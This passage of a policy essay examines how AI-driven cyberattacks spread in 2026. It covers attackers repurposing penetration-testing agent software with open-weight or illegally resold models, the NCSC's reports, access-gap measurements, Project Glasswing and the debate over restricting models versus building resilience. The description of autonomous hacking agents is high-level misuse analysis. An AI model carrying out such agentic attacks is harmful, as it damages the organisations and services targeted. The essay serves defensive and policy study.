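The wider change came that autumn. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold", with attackers increasingly deploying groups of autonomous agents instead of typing simple requests to a chatbot. Eight days later the NCSC published Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post about what it had seen since September. Martin (2026) summarises the post in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the programs involved.

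The NCSC attributes this to attackers getting hold of ready-made agent software. Security companies and researchers built it for authorised testing, in which an organisation pays specialists to attack its systems and report what they find. The software gives a language model a task, carries out the steps the model generates, and returns the results so that the model can generate the next steps. Attackers combined it with cheap, capable open-weight models, or with access to commercial models that they bought from illegal resellers.

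The agents exploited no new weaknesses and used ordinary security tools that a typical attacker could already obtain. But they reduced the knowledge and persistence an attack required. Previously an attacker had to learn which tool to use, make sense of its output, choose the next step and repeat this for every target. An agent does all of this faster, searches more thoroughly, learns from its failures at once and costs little to run. An organisation's forgotten access key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can find it in minutes.

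*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks interrupted services and others gave attackers access they could use later. The agents were easy to detect because they were noisy, but the NCSC warns that later versions may be stealthier.

The delays that slowed Penda Health's clinics hardly applied here. Attackers could easily get the software and a model. The agent needed little instruction, adapted itself to each target, and used complements that were already available. Other people had already adapted the technology for attackers, much as drone makers had for the Islamic State.

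### How a long lag can end suddenly

When each attacker has to learn the same skills separately, adoption is gradual because some people learn faster than others. A packaged tool removes most of that learning for everyone at once. Suppose 2% of attackers can already use agents well, and that this share follows the logistic formula. With a growth rate k of 0.5 a year, roughly the rate at which American businesses have been taking up AI, half of attackers would be able to use agents well in nearly eight years. If a ready-made product raised k to 6 a year, it would take about eight months.

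The two cases look the same until the product appears. Someone who studied the forums in July 2026 and extended the trend would have expected several more slow years. So if most attackers are held back by the lack of a skill that software could supply, a long period of little misuse is weak evidence that the next year will be quiet.

It is less clear why the change came in September and not a year earlier. By the end of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group had already caught a Chinese state group trying out ready-made software of roughly this kind. One plausible explanation is that the models were not good enough. Forum members had found open-weight models slow and weak, but by November 2026 the NCSC was calling them cheap and capable. The software may also have improved, or word of it may have taken time to spread.

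If attackers were waiting for better models, then much of this lag was like farmers' wait for a more versatile tractor, or the wait that Patel describes among businesses. In that case, attackers were not especially slow to learn, and faster progress in AI would have made the rise come sooner. If the main obstacle was slow word of mouth, better models alone would have made less difference. Nobody has yet published the data needed to decide between these explanations, such as which models the attackers used and when they first obtained the software.

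Packaging worked so well because an agent can carry out every step of this kind of attack on a computer. For laboratory work, a package would have to include the physical steps, through either a robot or a company willing to do them. If the agent only planned the work, a novice would still have to keep the cells alive.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The forum study and the autumn reports seem to disagree, but they mostly describe different people at different times:

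| Source | Whom it covers | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | People who post on open forums | November 2022 to December 2025 | Little benefit outside fraud, spam and harassment |
| Hughes and colleagues | People who post on open forums | January to July 2026 | Wide use for programming, effective mainly for the skilled |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Mainly state hackers | Late 2025 | Faster preparation, no autonomous agents seen in attacks |
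| Google Threat Intelligence Group | State hackers and criminals | Autumn 2026 | Autonomous agents increasingly in use |
| Martin, on the NCSC | Organisations reporting attacks | From September 2026 | A marked rise in AI-assisted attacks |

The forum data end about two months before the rise began. They also leave out state hackers, though hostile states were behind three quarters of the past year's attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power supplies, according to Computer Weekly.

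Reports on the first half of 2026 disagree. Google described industrial-scale use of AI in May, while Hughes and colleagues were still finding little on the forums except routine programming. They studied different populations, which explains part of the disagreement. Google's wording probably explains some of it too, since the same team announced a new phase in November 2025 and then found no breakthroughs in its next report.

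The researchers and the companies also measured different things. Hughes and colleagues asked whether AI had changed who could commit cybercrime and how much they earned from it. The NCSC counted incidents in which attackers had used agents. Attacks can increase a lot even if most attackers make little profit, as the spam websites show.

Hughes and colleagues expected change to come in much this way, if at all. They argue that the criminal underground has no money for research and rarely invents anything, but is good at adapting mature tools built by companies, academics and governments. They expected that new criminal markets would probably emerge once ordinary businesses had made AI agents work. Their test for a breakthrough may have been too strict, because they looked for criminals selling new AI tools to one another, and criminals don't need to buy tools that legitimate developers give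 away.

### Headline percentages

Security companies often publish figures for the share of attacks that involve AI, but these figures are weak evidence about timing. Hughes and colleagues point out that such companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon and generally don't release their data for others to check. Google's November findings came with Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a notice that also promotes the company's own AI defence product. The findings may still be correct, but the promotion is a reason to look for confirmation from a source without a product to sell.

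The percentages would be hard to interpret even if every vendor were impartial. Suppose the share of fraudulent emails written with AI rises from 20% to 80%. Criminals may be sending as many handwritten emails as before and sixteen times as many AI-written ones, which would quadruple the total. Or they may be sending the same total and using AI to write more of it. Only the first would mean more fraud. A vendor also has to guess which emails a model wrote, and it sees only the emails sent to its customers.

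The claim that AI did 90% of the work in an attack has a different weakness, since the share of steps AI carried out doesn't measure how much the attack depended on people. If an agent checks 900 addresses and a person then makes the ten decisions that get the attackers in, AI has carried out almost 99% of the steps, yet the attack would have failed without the person. It would be more useful to know how many attacks of a given kind succeed each month and how skilled the people behind them are.

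The NCSC has no product to sell, and its account is more persuasive because it plays down the novelty of the attacks. But it does want organisations to take security more seriously, and it has published no count to support the phrase "marked rise". Some of the increase could come from investigators learning to recognise AI agents, just as police learned to look for 3D-printed gun files.

Official figures can also be late. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were finding many more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. The NCSC's annual review, published that day, covered the year to 31 August, so it stopped just before the increase the agency described three weeks later.

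### The NCSC's view to 2028

In *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), the NCSC judges it "highly likely" that by 2028 criminals will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. The NCSC also expects China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. China is probably the best equipped to carry out an AI-powered attack on infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

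The agency thinks attackers are more likely to use AI to expand existing methods than to find new flaws, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). AI can find new flaws. The week before, governments and companies had been hurrying to fix two critical ones that AI had helped to discover in a programming language used by 70% of websites. But an attacker has little reason to search for unknown flaws while so many organisations have not fixed the known ones. So a model's most impressive test results may be a poor guide to how attackers will first use it.

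The NCSC has predicted the kind of harm better than its timing. In January 2024 it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. When that period ended, the forums showed little change outside fraud, spam and harassment, and Google had seen no breakthrough among state hackers. In May 2025 the NCSC predicted that AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027, which was about right. In a June 2026 lecture, described in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said attackers would probably be using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale by 2028. The marked rise in attacks of this general kind began about three months later.

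## The delay as time to prepare

The NCSC had been warning about AI-assisted attacks for more than two and a half years when it saw them rise in autumn 2026. Hospitals, companies and governments could have used that time to improve their defences. Whether a delay like this is long enough depends on how soon attackers can get a capable model, how long they take to learn to use it, and how long defenders need to prepare.

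### Why access gets harder to restrict

Toner, who coined the term "adaptation buffer", agrees with advocates of strict AI control that advanced models could make devastating attacks much easier, that somebody will attempt them, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she rejects their conclusion that governments must keep dangerous models out of circulation permanently.

Her reason is that training the most capable model gets more expensive every year, while matching an older one gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

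Toner therefore separates two kinds of target for policy. A *frontier target* is the most advanced models at any given time. Only a few companies can afford to build them, so a government can keep track of those companies. A *fixed-capability target* is any model that can do a particular thing, such as help a novice attack a power grid, and more people can afford one every year. In her analogy, if a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

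Preventing misuse means keeping a fixed level of capability out of reach, so controls would have to become more intrusive each year while working less well. Toner is more sympathetic to using chip export controls to limit who can build the largest computing clusters, but those controls can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

### Lengthening the buffer and using it

Toner sees two ways to gain time to prepare. Limited restrictions can delay when a capability becomes widely available, and she values the existing practice of keeping the newest models private for a while. Better forecasting can let people start preparing sooner. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had written that its models were close to that point. The laboratory trial with 153 novices that summer found no significant benefit,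 so her forecast may have been early. When a defence takes years to build, an early warning is much better than a late one, though too many false alarms would make people stop listening.

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide how to use the delay. They distinguish two ways to reduce harm from AI. One is to change which systems exist and who can use them. The other is *adaptation*, which reduces the harm that a given system does once it has spread. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and building flood defences. In their account of how harm arises, a developer creates a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation can target the use, the initial harm or the wider effects.

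A weapons manufacturer can prepare for criminals who use AI to write deceptive emails to its staff. It can make employees' contact details harder to find, which Bernardi and colleagues call *avoidance*. *Defence* would be training staff to recognise such emails and letting very few employees open sensitive files. If a criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted on the server make the stolen ones less valuable, which is a form of *remedy*. For an attack on a power grid, remedies include backup systems and plans for rapid repair. Some of these measures take much longer than others. A company can restrict access to its files in weeks, while a second supply line for a hospital may take years.

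### A simple sum

The time that defenders have to spare is

usable margin = access gap + attackers' learning time - defenders' deployment time

The access gap runs from the day a closed model first shows a dangerous capability to the day attackers can get a model with the same capability and no effective safeguards. Learning time is how long they then need to do something harmful with it. Deployment time also starts when the closed model first shows the capability, and ends when defenders have protection in place. Two examples, with made-up numbers of months, give opposite results:

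| Threat | Access gap | Learning time | Deployment time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices attempting laboratory work | 6 | 18 | 15 | +9 |
| Criminals using ready-made hacking software | 6 | 1 | 12 | -5 |

In the first case defenders finish nine months early. In the second they are exposed for five months.

The sum leaves out several things that could reduce the margin. Attackers can practise on weaker models while they wait for a better one, which shortens the learning time. The access gap almost disappears when attackers buy illegal access to a closed model, as some did in 2026, or when a model leaks. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

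Organisations also differ in how fast they prepare. Suppose that attacks begin in month 7, as in the second row, and that the share of organisations with protection follows the logistic curve, with T at 12 months and k at 0.4 a month. Only 12% are protected when the attacks begin, so an attacker can choose targets from the rest. The protected share reaches 90% in the middle of month 18.

### Four to eight months

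Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the access gap for hacking by testing models on 70 short tasks and in simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months.

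The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of a closed model from February. But the gap may have stopped narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that GLM-5.3, the next version, trailed by six to seven months. Estimates for the same model can also vary by test. AISI placed DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind on its short tasks, while the forecasting company FutureSearch cites a CAISI estimate of eight months.

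Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for the closed Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later. GLM-5.2 had a smaller advantage, at $6.12 against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Waiting a few months can therefore save an attacker a lot of money, though two comparisons at advertised prices don't establish a steady rate of decline. An attacker who waits longer can also gain privacy by running a model on their own computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip trailed the best models by a year or less.

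An average gap may be misleading after a sudden advance. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. In July CAISI still found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. If the usual gap of four to eight months applied, open-weight models would have matched April's best between August and December. That timing fits the rise in attacks from September, but it doesn't prove that open-weight models caused the rise.

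AISI tested only hacking. On Epoch AI's broader index, open-weight models were four months behind on average in the first part of 2026, but a model's lag in biology can be longer or shorter.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. The project let about 50 organisations use Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws before attackers had anything as good. They had more than 10,000 findings by early June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, and Anthropic was giving more security teams access after vetting them (The Hacker News, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*).

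Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the fix. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws it has reported in open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings on the list and only 217 marked as fixed, or about one in 175. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 fixes. Someone also has to check every report. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports they received did not describe real vulnerabilities.

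VulnCheck is a security company with products to sell, and its count leaves out much of the project. The German site KIberblick compared the count with Anthropic's data and found some of the criticism fair and some based on a misreading. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the count omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Even on a generous reading, AI sped up the search for flaws in open-source software far more than it sped up repairs. Cowen's argument about the weakest contributor applies to defenders as well.

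*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, July 2026) suggested that defenders might have needed only a few weeks' head start. Its examples were Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, which control their own code and employ people to fix it. The list of unfixed flaws suggests that volunteers need far longer.

### The risks of patching in a hurry

The organisations that use the software then have to install the fixes. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November 2026, and Apple fixed more than 300 in a single release in October, according to Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*. When Goldstein ran technology for the city of Chicago, he would delay installing a fix so that others could find out whether it broke anything. He thinks this delay is now too risky. In autumn 2026, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, the programming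 language behind most websites, and attackers were exploiting them within days of the warning. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. In October, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model could take advantage of this before users had received the update.

Installing fixes quickly carries its own risk. In November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, American air traffic and an internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA's outage on fixes for PHP, after which some systems did "not come back up". The NSA itself referred to scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft traced its failure to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, but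 did not say what the fix was for.

The government and the companies found no sign of an attack in any of these outages, and officials have linked only the NSA's outage to flaws that AI discovered. So the outages are weak evidence that AI has overwhelmed the people who maintain these systems. But they do show that a defender who rushes can cause the same kind of damage as an attacker.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI helps attackers more than defenders for now, and *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises one of his main reasons. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's program often gets no such signal, and it works on live systems, where a bad change can cut off staff or customers. A person therefore has to weigh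 each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon wrote that some directors would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that did the same damage, except that the board can't reprimand an attacker.

Chismon advises organisations to start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising reports of new threats, and not to wait for automated defence to mature. Other official bodies broadly agree about the near term. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also expects attackers to benefit more at first. AISI is more hopeful about the longer term. Its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems, detect intruders and respond automatically, and argues that preparing now will help defenders keep an advantage.

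Much of the defenders' delay has nothing to do with AI. Martin reports that the NCSC believes standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen in the recent attacks. Many organisations have not adopted that practice. When attackers can use a capability within weeks, the defenders' diffusion lag may be the longest part of the total delay.

### DNA orders and vaccines

Attackers' need for laboratory skill probably gives defenders more time against biological attacks, but many of the defences also take longer to build. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases need long preparation. Nobody could create them in the weeks between a company discovering that a model is dangerous and releasing it.

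Screening DNA orders should be one of the quicker measures. The technical work can take months, although a change of policy can add years. Suppliers check what a customer has ordered and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, which takes software, trained staff and rules that apply to everyone. President Biden called for such rules in October 2023, and six months later the White House published a framework that applied to buyers with federal research funding. In May 2025, soon after the framework was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

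Vaccines depend on factories, trials and basic research. Regulators authorised the first covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That speed was exceptional, and it relied on many years of earlier work on related viruses and on the method of making the vaccine. Producing enough for most of the world took far longer. A government that wants spare factories, or a vaccine against a whole family of viruses, has to plan years ahead.

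In the earlier example, novices attempting laboratory work were ready after 24 months. If screening takes 18 months to set up, it is in place six months before they are ready. If vaccine capacity takes five years, it arrives three years too late. For a specialist who needs no time to learn, even the screening is a year late. Governments can avoid some of these delays by starting before a dangerous model exists. Kapoor and Narayanan note in their essay for the Knight Institute that better screening and closer tracking of dangerous materials help whether or not an attacker has used AI. Vaccine capacity would also help against natural epidemics.

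### Restricting access or building resilience

The clearest case for strict control that Toner has seen is a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI. By her account, they want governments to track advanced chips, companies to guard model files against theft, and developers to build in safeguards against misuse, all to keep dangerous capabilities from malicious people indefinitely.

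Their position is most persuasive for attacks that could kill a great many people and would take years to defend against. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, who don't propose an indefinite ban, describe perfect resilience to pathogens as nearly impossible. If defenders won't be ready for five years, each extra month without access prevents a month of exposure. The release of an open-weight model also can't be undone.

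Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions can gain a few months at most, since open-weight models trail the leading models so closely. To gain longer, a government would have to control which models companies may release, who may use them through the internet and perhaps what researchers may publish. They recall that when the American government tried to restrict encryption, it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his software. Courts and officials eventually abandoned the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They also call restriction brittle, because if it is the main defence, a single discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it before anyone has prepared another.

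They would rather spend the effort on better security for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, rewards for people who report flaws, and trusted experts who try to get past the controls on dangerous materials. They describe Project Glasswing as important but insufficient. They admit that this work takes money from legislators and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American government is bad at both. The government may therefore not manage either in the few months they expect to have.

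Toner's view lies between these. She supports delaying the spread of a new capability as long as people use the time to adapt, but she would not rely on any restriction to last permanently. She also suspects the two sides disagree less than they seem to. When she presses advocates of strict control, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, and to worry at least as much about losing control of AI itself.

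In the sum, restrictions lengthen the access gap and resilience shortens deployment time, so a government can pursue both. But a restriction that also keeps the model from defenders may gain nothing. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe how the White House banned all access to Mythos in June 2026 over fears of cyberattacks, then lifted the ban by the end of the month. If such a ban delays attackers and defenders by a month each, the margin stays the same. Giving defenders the model before everyone else, as Project Glasswing does, can increase the margin.

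Open-weight models complicate this, because defenders use them too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, replies that criminals can change their methods in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

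### Quiet periods and rapid progress

A long delay could also make people less likely to prepare. A director who hears warnings for two years and sees little harm may reasonably spend money on things other than security. In September 2026 Martin reported that nobody had seen attacks rise in step with the record number of fixes, but the NCSC later dated the marked rise it reported to that month. Goldstein says the result of security spending is "the bad day that doesn't happen", so the return is never visible.

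Defenders can lose the whole benefit of the delay if they wait for the first attack before preparing. If they then need 12 months to prepare, they are exposed for those 12 months whether the attack came after six months or six years. To benefit from a diffusion lag, people have to act on a forecast while sceptics can truthfully say that nothing has happened.

Toner wrote that if her argument left anyone thinking "we can all relax", she had written it badly, and that each threat would need several ambitious projects carried out urgently. She also doubts that adaptation would work if AI advanced very quickly. Governments might then face several new kinds of misuse within a few years, along with economic upheaval and conflict between states. Somebody might also find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would eliminate the access gap.

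Advances in AI hacking may already be coming at close to that pace. On 1 December 2026, eight months after the jump in April, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If defenders need 12 months to adjust to each advance and a new one comes every eight, the next will always arrive before they have finished adjusting to the last. The NCSC advised connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours.
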